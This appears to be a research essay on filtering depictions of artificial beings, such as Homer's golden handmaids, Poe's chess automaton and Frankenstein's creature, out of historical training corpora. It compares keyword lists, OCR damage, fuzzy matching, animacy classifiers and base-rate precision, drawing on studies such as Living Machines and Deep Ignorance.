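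Which rule is better depends on why the designer wants to filter. The argument from characters is about personas a model might adopt, and a persona needs aims, so the strict rule fits it fairly well. The strict rule may even remove too much, since the golden handmaids are helpful, intelligent and obedient, much like the well-behaved AIs in the documents that improved Tice and colleagues' models. A designer who cared only about behaviour might add a fifth criterion, hostility to the maker, and keep the handmaids.

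Even the broad rule is too narrow for a designer who wants a model with no concept of an artificial agent. The psalm's point depends on the idea that a thing with a mouth might be able to speak. Poe's readers had to understand the claim that a machine was playing chess to follow his case against it. Removing the concept would require a third rule that covers any passage raising the idea, whether the writer asserts, supposes or denies it. That rule would remove at least eight of these ten passages, including the psalm and a central argument in the philosophy of mind.

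A filter could reasonably keep the denials anyway. A model trained on Psalm 115 and Descartes, but not on *Frankenstein*, would learn that people make lifelike things and that those things have no minds. That is a fairly accurate picture of the technology of the time, and it gives the model no artificial character to imitate. The model could probably still form the idea of a made thing that has a mind, since it would only have to negate what it had read, but this would need to be tested.

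### Where a passage begins and ends

The verdicts in the table apply to a few sentences each, and some of them change if the passage gets longer. On the same page as the shoulder experiment, Poe argues that a real chess machine would never lose, because an inventor who had found the principle by which a machine could play one game could extend it to beat every opponent. The Turk sometimes lost, so Poe concludes that it was not a real machine. To prove that there was a man in the box, he had to describe a machine that plays chess better than any human. The broad rule removes that paragraph because it is a supposition about a made thing acting by itself.

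Huxley's lecture contains a similar passage, a long quotation from Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century naturalist from Geneva. Bonnet supposes that God could create an automaton that exactly imitates everything a person does. Objects would set its senses in motion, the senses would move its brain, and the brain would move its hands and feet. Its words would also be motions, representing judgments and reasoning. If God then gave it a soul that watched these movements and believed it was causing them, Bonnet writes, the result would be a man. Neither rule removes the lecture, which is about animals but contains this detailed description of an artificial mind.

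Huxley's opponents also imagined machines with minds. *Professor Huxley as a Machine*, a reply to him, compares the freedom he allowed people to that of "a conscious locomotive" that knows it will keep running while the stoker looks after the fire. Such machines kept appearing in arguments about whether people are machines, though nobody in this debate was proposing to build one.

If a designer judges text one paragraph at a time, the filter can remove the Bonnet quotation and keep the rest of Huxley's lecture. But it will also separate claims from the replies to them. The model could train on the professor's boast about iron slaves without Voltaire's answer, or on the answer without the boast. Judging whole documents avoids this, but it can remove a long lecture because of one quotation, or the whole *Iliad* because of a few lines about handmaids. Paragraphs are probably the better unit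 for old books, because so many of the relevant passages are digressions.

### What else a corpus holds

The ten passages leave out most of the famous artificial beings, and the same criteria divide those too.

- Talos is a bronze giant who guards Crete and throws rocks at approaching ships. In some ancient versions Hephaestus makes him, while in others he is the last survivor of a race of bronze men, so whether he meets the first criterion depends on which author the corpus contains.

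- The golem is a figure of clay or dust that a rabbi brings to life. In the Talmud, a man created by the sage Rava cannot answer when another rabbi speaks to him, so his understanding is doubtful. In later legends set in Prague, the golem follows orders and sometimes runs out of control.

- The brazen head is a talking head of brass that legend attributes to the medieval friar Roger Bacon, among others. In Robert Greene's Elizabethan play about Bacon, it speaks three times about time and then breaks. The strict rule probably covers it, since Greene's characters expect it to reveal secrets.

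- Olimpia, in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), is a clockwork woman whom a student takes for a professor's daughter and falls in love with. The student credits her with deep feeling, but Hoffmann doesn't, so she meets only the broad rule.

Real automata are another large group. Riskin describes the duck that Jacques Vaucanson showed in the 1730s, which flapped its wings, swallowed grain and appeared to digest it (the droppings were loaded in advance). The Jaquet-Droz family of clockmakers built a mechanical boy in the 1770s that could write any message of up to forty characters. Abbé Mical's two talking heads, from 1778, exchanged lines praising Louis XVI. The broad rule covers plain descriptions of these devices, but the strict rule does not, because their makers didn't claim that the devices understood anything.

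Churches had automata as well. Pilgrims in the fifteenth century went to Boxley Abbey in Kent to see the Rood of Grace, a crucifix whose figure of Christ rolled its eyes and bit its lip. In an old account that Riskin quotes, the writer explains that strings of hair moved the eyes and lips, but also describes the face the figure made "when it would pretend offence". The writer knew that the figure had no will and still wrote as if it chose its expression. A literal reader would keep this passage under both rules, since a person pulled the strings, but a less careful reader could easily remove it.

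Newspapers and reference books spread such material well beyond the works anyone would think to check. The Charleston Daily Courier reprinted Poe's essay within weeks of publication. In June 1836, the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* complained of seeing the essay quoted as a brilliant discovery "about a hundred and fifty times". It added that readers could find most of the argument in an Edinburgh encyclopaedia, under both "automaton" and "chess", and in David Brewster's popular book on natural magic. The notice, only two paragraphs long, is itself another passage about the automaton.

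Smith's iron slaves spread in the same way. His *Voltaire in the Crystal Palace* appeared in Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine, and a book about the Great Exhibition then reprinted it as a chapter, credited to "Christopher North", a pen name associated with the magazine. A search for Smith's name would miss that copy, and a reader couldn't tell from the title that the chapter contains a locomotive with a master.

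## How far does a keyword list get?

A short keyword list does badly on the ten test passages. It removes two, both of which a filter should keep. A keyword list is still the obvious tool to try first because it takes very little computation and anyone can see why it removed a given passage. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which compares ways of sorting notes from talks with companies, calls the keyword approach completely transparent but says it misses relevant text because the lists are never exhaustive, and flags irrelevant text because matching words doesn't capture meaning.

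A search for artificial beings in old books might start with six terms: "automaton", "android", "golem", "homunculus", "mechanical man" and "thinking machine". The table shows the matches when a reader applies these terms by hand to the sentences described in the previous section, counting plurals such as "automata" and ignoring capitals. The last column adds "machine" and "engine" to the list. A dash means nothing matches.

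| Passage | Strict rule | Broad rule | Six terms | With "machine" and "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden handmaids | Remove | Remove | – | – |
| Self-weaving shuttles | Keep | Remove | – | – |
| Idols of Psalm 115 | Keep | Keep | – | – |
| Machines in human form | Keep | Remove | – | "machines" |
| Frankenstein's creature | Remove | Remove | – | – |
| The chess-player | Keep | Keep | "automaton" | "automaton" |
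| The Book of the Machines | Remove | Remove | – | "machines" |
| Animals as automata | Keep | Keep | "automata" | "automata" |
| Servants like machines | Keep | Keep | – | "machines" |
| Iron slaves | Keep | Remove | – | – |

The six terms match only Poe, who argues that the automaton is a fraud, and Huxley, who is writing about frogs and people. Precision and recall are therefore zero under either rule. The longer list also matches Butler, Descartes and the harmless sentence about servants. Its recall is one third under both rules, and its precision is 20 percent under the strict rule and 40 percent under the broad one. Choosing five of the ten passages at random would do better on average, with a precision of 30 and 60 percent respectively.

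The ten passages make the list look slightly worse than it is, because most of them are hard cases. A random sample of old print would include plain descriptions of automata that use the word. The six terms would also catch the Descartes passage if the filter judged whole paragraphs, since he mentions "automata" shortly before the sentences about machines in human form. But the causes of the misses and false alarms would be present in any historical corpus.

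### Targets with no special word

Four of the six targets under the broad rule contain no word from either list. Homer describes the handmaids as golden and says what they can do. Frankenstein's creature talks about a creator and a master. Aristotle writes about a shuttle and a lyre, and the professor of mechanics about an iron slave that eats coal. The Talmud's story about Rava, usually counted among the golem legends, says only that he created a man. Homer's Greek applies the ancestor of "automaton" to the wheeled tripods, but English translators tend to write something like "of their own accord".

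A designer could add words that catch these passages, but those words would also remove unrelated text. "Handmaid" would remove much of the story of Hagar from the King James Bible, and "creator" would remove a large part of any collection of sermons. "Slave" would remove the American debate over slavery, and "shuttle" would remove writing about the textile trade. The list would have perfect recall on the ten passages, but only because the designer had already read them. The recall reported for the modern blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* calls for the same caution, because Tice and colleagues measured it on the same labelled documents they had tuned the list to catch.

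### Words that changed meaning

Most of the obvious words meant something else for at least part of the period that a historical corpus covers.

Observatories and almanac offices employed people called computers to work out tables by hand, so nearly every match for "computer" in text from before 1913 would refer to a clerk. Victorian manufacturers used "self-acting", which sounds like a translation of "automaton", for spinning mules, valves and other equipment that needed less attention than earlier models. A modern list would certainly include "robot", which in TypewriterLM's corpus could only match the old sense of peasant labour or a scanning error. In talkie's corpus, which runs to 1930, it would also match *R.U.R.* and writing about the play.

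The rarer terms are not much more reliable. "Homunculus" could mean the little man that alchemists hoped to grow in a flask, which is a target. It could also mean the tiny, ready-formed human that some early naturalists believed they would find in sperm, which is not a target because it has human parents. Laurence Sterne jokes about this second kind in the second chapter of *Tristram Shandy* (1759). From 1905, "The Thinking Machine" was the nickname of a very clever professor who solves crimes in Jacques Futrelle's stories. A keyword search can also miss targets. For example, a search for the whole word "android" would miss "androides", a form used in eighteenth-century reference books.

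"Automaton" could mean a clockwork figure, an animal or a dull person. A longer search phrase doesn't easily fix this ambiguity. Even "conscious automata", which seems more precise than "automata", matches a passage in Huxley's lecture that isn't about artificial beings.

A list for old text should therefore use the vocabulary of the time, including phrases such as "brazen head", "artificial man" and "steam man", and probably a different vocabulary for each period. Historical language models could help build such lists. *Stop Press! The Living Machine* (Wilson, 2023) describes training a model called BLERT on nineteenth-century books from restricted periods, which let the team see new words replacing old ones. But even a better list will miss passages that describe an artificial being without using a special term for it.

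### Adding "machine"

A keyword list without "machine" would miss Butler's treatise. Wilson (2010) notes in *Machine past, machine future*, a thesis on British thought between about 1870 and 1914, that the word "technology" was not yet available and that ideas of "the machine" came before it. A writer of that time discussing where technology was heading would very likely have written about machines.

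The word "machine" is a problem for a keyword list because people used it so broadly. The *What was a machine?* page from the research project Living with Machines describes asking volunteers to collect and sort the machines they found in nineteenth-century newspaper articles. Scales were "weighing machines", and prams could be machines too. "Engine" was also in use long before steam engines. The King James Bible has engines on the towers of Jerusalem for shooting arrows and great stones.

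Figures of speech add more false alarms. Wilson's 2023 post summarises "The Living Machine", an article he and his colleagues published that year in *Technology and Culture*. They counted the words that modified "machine" in a corpus drawn mostly from the British Library's digitised nineteenth-century books and newspapers, and "mere" came fifth. This surprised them, because the Victorians are supposed to have revered technology. Writers used "mere machine" very widely to express contempt for machines and for people who behaved like them.

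One of the most common ways of writing about a machine is therefore also a common way of writing about a person. The filter's designer could add an exception for any passage in which "mere" comes before "machine". That would keep the sentence about servants, but it would also let through a passage in which a writer claimed that his invention was no mere machine because it could think.

Wilson's team faced a related problem in historical research, where they wanted to find passages that described machines as living or people as mechanical. They concluded that a simple keyword search can't always find such language, so they devised "figurative search", which looks for turns of phrase and longer patterns of syntax. Some of the same researchers had earlier worked on *Living Machines* (Coll Ardanuy, Nanni and colleagues, 2020), which detected machines described as if alive by hiding the word for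 the machine and having a language model predict what might fill the gap.

Requiring two words together is an easier remedy. *FLUX* (2026), a pipeline for preparing modern web text, checks web addresses against three word lists. It rejects a page if the address contains one word from either of the two stricter lists or two words from the weakest. A version for old books could remove a paragraph only if it contained both a word for a machine and a word for a mental state or for power, such as "mind", "conscious", "feeling", "knowledge" or "rule".

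This would remove the prams and weighing machines, but it would change nothing in the last column of the table. All five passages would still match, including the three false alarms, because Butler's machines "rule", Descartes's act without "knowledge", Poe says that "mind" regulates the chess-player, Huxley's automata are "conscious", and the servants move without "feeling". People who deny that a thing has a mind use the same vocabulary as people who assert it. Nineteenth-century enthusiasm for industry would produce still more false alarms. Halamek (2021) shows in *Mechanical Transformations* that British writers of the industrial era often gave machines a sense of life and influence. Critics of industry then borrowed this language to describe the same machines as monsters. Only some of those passages are targets under the broad rule, and finding two words in the same paragraph isn't enough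 to identify them.

### Damaged print

A keyword can also fail to match because the scanning software misread it. Levine and colleagues reproduce a badly transcribed page of L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900) from talkie's training data, in which "Dorothy" appears as "Dor(|tliy" and "everything" as "everytliinff". If the software made the same mistake with "h" elsewhere, it would turn "machine" into "macliine", which wouldn't match the list.

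The book is also a good test because its Scarecrow, who was made by a farmer and wants brains, meets all four criteria for a target. The Tin Woodman is less clear because he was born a man and a tinsmith replaced his body piece by piece. The word "Scarecrow" survives the scan, but it is not on the list, and adding it would mostly match farming manuals. Both lists would miss the page even if it were transcribed perfectly.

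How often damage hides a word depends on the quality of the scan and the length of the word. If the software reads each letter correctly 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent, a nine-letter word such as "automaton" survives with probability

$$0.98^{9} \approx 0.83$$

so the list would miss about one occurrence in six. It would miss about a quarter of the occurrences of "thinking machine", which has fifteen letters. A text that keeps using the word is in little danger of slipping through whole. Poe names the automaton so often that no ordinary amount of damage would hide the essay. The passages at risk are those that mention an artificial being once.

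The measured rate of damage may be lower than this example suggests. Kocur ran four simple checks on every word of his Polish corpus, looking for stray symbols inside words, digits attached to letters, capitals in the middle of words, and longer words without vowels. The checks flagged 1.83 percent of the words in scanned text and 0.26 percent in clean transcriptions, so he estimates the true rate of damage as the difference, 1.57 percent. That is probably an underestimate, because a misreading made of ordinary letters, such as "Macliine" for "Machine", passes all four checks.

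Simple cleaning with regular expressions (patterns for finding and replacing strings of characters) recovers much of the learning efficiency that a model loses on scanned text, and it helps keyword lists somewhat too. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) uses typical cleaning steps to compare texts, such as removing digits and punctuation and rejoining words split by line breaks. *TimeCapsule* (2026), a project that trains on Victorian text, replaces the long s, an old letter that scanning software easily mistakes for an f. It keeps old spellings such as "connexion", so a keyword list would have to allow for them.

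None of this restores letters the software got wrong. Removing the punctuation from "Dor(|tliy" leaves "Dortliy". Transcribing the page again with a modern vision-language model would be more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that such models insert modern facts into old text. Leaving the damage in place is also unsafe, because a model still learns from damaged text, only less efficiently, and could pick up the idea of an artificial being from a passage the list couldn't match.

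Fuzzy matching accepts words that are close to a keyword as well as exact matches. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. "Macliine" is at distance 2 from "machine", so a search that allows two edits would find it. ("Dortliy" is at distance 3 from "Dorothy", so the same search would miss it.)

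Fuzzy matching also produces more false alarms, especially for short words. "Solemn", "Salem" and "golden" are all at distance 2 from "golem". A fuzzy search for "golem" would therefore catch Hephaestus's golden handmaids, but only because of the word "golden", and it would catch every other use of that word too. Allowing only one edit for short words would avoid these matches, but a search for "robot" would still match "root" and "Robt", a common abbreviation of Robert.

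*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) reports false matches from fuzzy matching in a different task, deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. A method that compares three-letter sequences made no false matches on random pairs of unrelated names. On unrelated names that shared a distinctive word, it made false matches 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for exact matching. The percentages won't carry over to old books, but they suggest that anyone who tests a fuzzy keyword list on random words will greatly overestimate its precision.

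### What a word list removed from the web

The best-known failure of a keyword list in language model training involved C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot of the web and used to train the T5 model. They deleted every document that contained any word from a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words", which had been compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later examined the deleted documents.

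Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that a blocklist had removed from web text and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list removed 42 percent of documents whose language looked most like African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. It also could not catch hateful or lewd text that avoided the listed words. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

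Their totals contain another warning for anyone working with books. The list cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million, a loss of under 8 percent, but it cut the number of tokens from 198 billion to 156 billion, a loss of 21 percent. The deleted documents must therefore have been more than three times as long, on average, as the ones that survived. This is what one would expect if many matches were incidental, because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. If a listed word turns up by chance with probability $p$ at each position, a document of $n$ words contains at least one with probability

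$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

A keyword rule that deletes few web pages could delete most novels, because a longer text is more likely to contain a chance match. With an average of one chance match per 100,000 words, a 400-word web page has a 0.4 percent risk of deletion, and a 100,000-word novel has a 63 percent risk.

Filtering by paragraph avoids most of the waste of removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes medical text from a modern corpus. Its document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

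More recent audits also found large errors. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the C4 list and six other filters on web text that names people. The C4 list removed 4.2 percent of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3 percent of those that named Western men. A list of slurs, also meant to make a corpus less harmful, removed less than 1 percent for every group they checked. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked two annotators about 500 sentences, and the annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of what four filters flagged. Two of those filters were word lists, including the C4 list, and two were classifiers. The true error rate is probably lower, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which different systems disagreed.

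A list of artificial beings would also affect some subjects more than others. Nearly all the text it removed for the word "golem" would be Jewish folklore or mysticism, or writing about them, and a corpus of English books from 1800 to 1913 contains little of that material to begin with.

### Names, titles and first passes

Lists work best on strings that have only one meaning. Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to delete modern libraries' ownership stamps from scanned books. A stamp such as "Harvard College Library" is unlikely to appear as a metaphor in a Victorian novel.

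A designer can also remove *Frankenstein*, *Erewhon* and *R.U.R.* by searching the library catalogue for their titles. This should find bad scans as well as good ones, since the catalogue entry doesn't depend on how well the software read the pages. It also finds some of the multiple editions that duplicate-detection software misses. It doesn't find extracts in anthologies, long quotations in reviews, or magazine pieces that reappear as chapters under another author's name.

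Proper names inside the text are nearly as useful, though some require variants. "Vaucanson", "Kempelen" and "Maelzel" will mostly find discussions of automata, but many of those, like Poe's, deny that the machine acts on its own. "Talos" will miss "Talus", the iron man in Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*. English writers often spelled the name of Hoffmann's clockwork woman, Olimpia, as "Olympia", but adding that spelling will also find the site of the ancient games. "Hephaestus" will miss many older translations of the *Iliad*, which call him Vulcan.

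For everything else, a list makes more sense as a first pass that selects passages for a slower and better judge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tested a list both alone and as a first pass, on modern text about biological weapons and related topics. Used alone, the list rejected any document with at least two blocked terms. As a first pass, it sent those documents to a classifier, which produced fewer false alarms but let more of the dangerous text through. Using the list alone removed more of the unwanted knowledge.

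Filtering in stages can save a lot of compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a search through a web corpus for factual documents worth keeping. Running the best classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. A series of filters, with the early ones designed to let nearly all the relevant documents through, kept about 95 percent of those documents using less than a tenth of the compute.

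But a first pass also limits what the judge can achieve, because the judge never receives the passages that the list missed. The system's recall is the list's recall multiplied by the judge's recall on the passages the list flags. With the eight-term list, even a perfect judge would find only a third of the targets among the ten test passages. It would correctly clear the passages about Poe, Huxley and the servants, but it would never receive the ones about the golden handmaids or Frankenstein's creature.

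A designer who starts with a list therefore has to check the text it did not match, which is slow when targets are rare. If one paragraph in a thousand is a target and the list catches a third of them, a reader would find about seven missed targets in 10,000 unmatched paragraphs.

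## Can a trained classifier tell a living machine from a figure of speech?

A trained classifier can often tell when a writer describes a machine as if it were alive, but has more trouble telling whether the writer means it literally. The closest direct test is *Living Machines*, a 2020 study by Coll Ardanuy and colleagues, in which a method based on guessing a hidden word did somewhat better than ordinary classifiers. But the study's "living machine" label also covers many figures of speech. The passages a filter is meant to remove are probably so rare in old print that even if a much more accurate classifier were run on a whole library, most of the text it removed would be harmless.

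A classifier learns from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be a target. The designer sets a threshold, and the filter removes everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall but removes more harmless text. Unlike a keyword list, a classifier can use the words around "machine", so it might be able to distinguish a thinking machine from a weighing machine.

### Labelling the machines

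The study's sentences come from the British Library's digitised nineteenth-century books, a collection of about 48,200 volumes. The team looked for sentences with one of 19 words for machinery, such as "engine", "boiler" or "dynamo". Most of these sentences treat the machine as an object, so a random sample would have contained few that treat it as alive. The team therefore scored the sentences with several imperfect methods, divided the scores into four bands and drew a fixed number of sentences from each.

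Six annotators, including historians, literary scholars and computational linguists, first read 100 sentences in which a blank replaced "machine" or "machines". They chose "human", "horse" or "machine" for each blank, and picked "machine" only 62 percent of the time. They then rated how alive the machine was in the same sentences.

Agreement was low on both tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.32 for the blanks and 0.43 for the ratings. One annotator would often rate a machine as definitely alive where another rated it as definitely lifeless, especially in similes and metaphors. One difficult sentence calls a man "a mere machine, unconscious of the operations of his own mind". Some annotators thought such comparisons made the person lifeless. Others pictured a hybrid of human and machine, which made the machine seem alive.

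The team settled this with guidelines that count a machine as animate if the writer gives it feelings, a soul, human skills or the traits of a living thing. "Mere machine" comparisons also count as animate, but a second label, humanness, applies only to machines that the writer portrays as sentient and capable of human emotions. Using these rules on 100 new sentences, five experts reached an agreement alpha of 0.74 for animacy but only 0.50 for humanness. The machine is animate in 201 of the finished dataset's 593 sentences, and in 81 of those it also has the humanness label.

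The strict rule depends on whether the writer attributes aims or understanding to a made thing. This is closer to humanness than to animacy, and the experts agreed less about humanness, so people who label old passages by the rule will probably disagree too. Even if a classifier perfectly reproduced one expert's labels, another expert would still consider it wrong fairly often.

### Guessing the hidden word

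The method assumes that a sentence portrays a machine as alive if the machine appears where a reader would expect a living thing. One of the team's examples is "And why should one say that the machine does not live?"

1. The method blanks out "machine".

2. BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, suggests fillers and gives each a score. The top eight here are "man", "person", "other", "child", "king", "patient", "one" and "stranger".

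3. The method looks up each filler in WordNet, a database that sorts the meanings of nouns into categories. A filler counts as 1 if it is a kind of living thing and 0 if not. Some words could be either (a "dresser" is a piece of furniture or a person), so the method picks the meaning whose definition best fits the sentence.

4. It then takes the average over the top $k$ fillers, where $w_i$ is BERT's score for filler $i$ and $a_i$ is 1 or 0:

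$$s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

In the example, "man" has a score of 5.08 and the other seven fillers have scores between 4.11 and 4.45. If the method used only these eight, and counted "other" and "one" as lifeless, $s$ would be 0.76. The method classifies the machine as animate if $s$ exceeds a threshold. The team chose the threshold using 178 of the labelled sentences and kept the other 415 for testing.

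The table shows F-scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The team first averaged precision and recall over the animate and inanimate classes, so that the two classes count equally. For comparison, they tested most methods on translated stories, many of them folk tales, in which nearly every noun names something plainly alive or plainly lifeless.

| Method | Stories | Machines |
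|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner class | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| BERT classifier, noun only | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| BERT classifier, noun and three words either side | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Masking, sentence only | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Masking, with the sentences before and after | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| The same, with BERT trained further on books from before 1850 | – | 0.79 |

In the stories, the noun alone is nearly enough to tell whether something is alive, as with "merchant's daughter" or "need". For machines, the best ordinary classifiers score only about 0.71, and a classifier given only the noun does almost as well, probably by learning that writers use "machine" figuratively more often than "boiler". Masking doesn't use the noun, so its higher score has to come from context. The differences between the versions of BERT were not statistically significant.

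All the methods did worse on humanness. The best one's F-score fell from 0.79 to 0.63.

The guessing model's predictions also depend on the period of the text it was trained on. Given "They were told that the machine stopped working" with "machine" hidden, the version trained on books from before 1850 predicted "men" and "prisoners", while the version for the 1890s predicted "mercury" and "machinery". A filter that used one model for a corpus covering two centuries would therefore fit some decades better than others.

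### Why "animate" is not enough

A machine can count as animate in this study without being an artificial agent. One sentence describes a runaway engine "coming up at every revolution of her wheels", and another describes a machine that "squeaked a pitiful warning" as its brake held it back. The annotators gave each sentence both labels, but neither writer seems to think the machine has a mind, so the strict rule would keep both sentences. Another sentence labelled for humanness describes a "poor crazy machine" that someone puts back together with great skill, but this machine seems to be an injured man's body.

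The dataset also includes the test passage that compares servants to mere machines. The annotators labelled it as animate but without humanness. A filter trained on the animacy labels would therefore learn to remove the passage, although both the strict and the broad rule keep it because it is about people. Training on the humanness labels would solve this, but people and classifiers find humanness the hardest label to assign.

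The passage about iron slaves isn't in the dataset, but the method's result is fairly easy to predict. If the sentence contained the word "locomotive", the method would blank it out and leave the words about slaves and feeding "him". BERT would almost certainly fill the blank with words for people or animals, so the method would mark the locomotive as animate, which is correct under the broad rule but not the strict one. If the sentence called the locomotive only an iron slave, without using the word "locomotive", the method would find no machine word to blank out and would skip the sentence.

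The method would also miss some of the clearest targets, because it detects normally lifeless nouns used where a living thing is expected. Homer's golden handmaids and Frankenstein's creature have names that already suggest living things, and they talk and act like people, so the method would find no mismatch. A designer could add "handmaid" to the words the method blanks out, but then it would score every human handmaid as animate too, because it doesn't distinguish beings that were made from those that were born.

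### Newer tests of the same sentences

Later language models seem to have improved on the 2020 results, but probably not by much. In *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided the machine sentences into 197 for training, 198 for tuning and 198 for testing. Always answering "inanimate" would be right 64 percent of the time. A simple model that counts words scored 78 percent, and a BERT classifier scored 84 percent. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model that saw only instructions and ten examples, scored 87 percent. With so few test sentences, the margins of error for BERT and Llama overlap. These scores are accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the 2020 F-scores.

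Bamman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the sentences under meaningless labels and asked what distinguished the two groups. It identified "the mechanical nature of humans or the human-like qualities of machines". This describes the animate class well, but a class that combines the two doesn't suit a filter, which would need to keep the sentences about mechanical humans and remove some of those about human-like machines.

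Another of their tests is encouraging for trained classifiers. The task was to find sentences in fiction that introduce strange new technology, a category that literary researchers had defined for their own study. A BERT classifier trained on 609 sentences scored 88 percent, while GPT-4o scored 56 percent, about the same as always giving the more common answer. The strict and broad rules also define new categories, so a few hundred labelled passages might help more than a larger model. The prompted models in these tests are now old, though, and newer ones may follow such definitions better.

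*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the circuits, or connected parts of a model, that handle animacy. It also reviews experiments in which people tended to interpret animate things as the agents in a sentence. This fits the idea behind masking, but it also suggests why figures of speech are a problem, because an engine that "refuses" to start is grammatically an agent. A detector that used a model's internal state could perhaps find animacy more reliably, but it would still have to determine whether the thing was artificial and whether the writer meant the description literally.

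### Rare targets in a large library

A third of the machines in the animacy dataset are labelled animate, but that share reflects how the team chose the sentences. The passages a filter targets are much rarer in a whole corpus, so a classifier's precision is lower there.

Talkie's 260 billion tokens make 520 million passages of 500 tokens each. Nobody seems to have counted how many describe artificial beings, so suppose one in 10,000 does. That would be 52,000 passages, about as much text as 240 copies of *Frankenstein*. Suppose also that a classifier removes 95 percent of these passages and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

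| | Targets | Harmless passages |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 52,000 | 519,948,000 |
| Removed | 49,400 | about 5.2 million |
| Kept | 2,600 | about 514.7 million |

The classifier removes more than a hundred harmless passages for every target it catches, so its precision is 0.94 percent. If targets were ten times as common, precision would still be only about 9 percent. To reach 50 percent at the original base rate, the classifier could remove at most about one in 10,500 harmless passages.

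The assumed error rate of 1 percent is also much lower than any method achieved in the animacy tests. The best masking method averaged 77 percent recall across the two classes. If its recall was the same for both, it would wrongly mark 23 percent of ordinary sentences about machines as animate.

Low precision matters less for the corpus as a whole than for particular subjects. The classifier in the example removes only about 1 percent of the corpus, or 2.6 billion tokens, and a random loss of that size would hardly affect a model. But the false alarms would mostly be passages that resemble targets, such as arguments about souls and descriptions of clockwork, so those subjects could lose a large share of their text.

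A second classifier could recheck the removed passages. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, the two together would remove about 47,000 targets and 52,000 harmless passages. Precision would rise to 47 percent, but missed targets would roughly double to 5,070. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because if one classifier mislabels a sentence about conscious automata, another probably will too.

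It would also be very hard to check that recall was really 95 percent, because the 2,600 missed targets would be scattered among 515 million kept passages, about one in 198,000. A person who read 10,000 kept passages would most likely find none and could easily conclude that the filter had missed nothing.

### A filter that worked on modern text

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered out text related to biological weapons, shows how a list of terms and a classifier can work together on a very large corpus. To make the list, a large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 relevant biology papers and then checked each term separately. The team dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178, including "phlebovirus" and "hemadsorption".

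The list caught 98 percent of the targets in two test sets, with a precision of 58 percent in one and 44 percent in the other. More than a third of the test documents were targets, so precision was probably lower on real web text, where the list flagged 8.42 percent of documents. One version of the pipeline sent these to a classifier and removed only those that scored above 0.5, which were 0.94 percent of all documents. If the classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine of the flagged documents was a target.

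The classifier was a version of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, fine-tuned on 198,184 documents. Experts labelled some of these, and a large language model labelled the others. Almost all the experts' examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the same content in other kinds of document. Someone building a filter for old text would have a similar problem, because a classifier trained on novels about artificial men might not recognise an artificial man in a sermon.

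For its main experiments, the team set the threshold at 0.0105 because it preferred to lose some harmless text rather than let dangerous text through. At that threshold, the classifier removed about 5 percent of the documents in the last stage of training, compared with 2 percent at 0.5. The most compute-intensive version of the pipeline took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs and added 0.83 percent to the compute needed for training.

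The filtering worked well. When asked about the removed subjects without being shown the possible answers, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the filtered models scored 24 to 27 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. The filtered models also resisted further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

The same approach will probably work less well on old text. Virology has thousands of words that rarely appear anywhere else, while a story about a living statue can consist entirely of common ones. The biology project also started with expert labels, which belong to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make and also covers other subjects. The nearest equivalent for old machines is a set of 593 sentences labelled for a different purpose.

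A more basic difference is between knowledge and behaviour. EleutherAI suggests that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but may not work for general tendencies, which it can pick up in many ways. Other researchers had found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. The idea of an artificial agent seems closer to a general tendency, because a model could form it by combining what it knows about making things with what it knows about minds, whereas it can't guess the details of a laboratory method.

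### A filter that let the New Deal through

Talkie's anachronism filter is a closer comparison because it ran on historical text. Levine and colleagues trained a model to classify whole documents by their n-grams (short runs of consecutive words or characters). Such a classifier can learn, for example, that "President Roosevelt signed" followed by the name of a New Deal law doesn't belong in text from before 1931.

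The filter missed enough text that talkie still learned about the New Deal. When asked who was president in 1936 and which important laws he signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws on industrial recovery, agriculture and banking. It got some of the dates wrong, which might mean it had learned from scattered mentions rather than a proper history.

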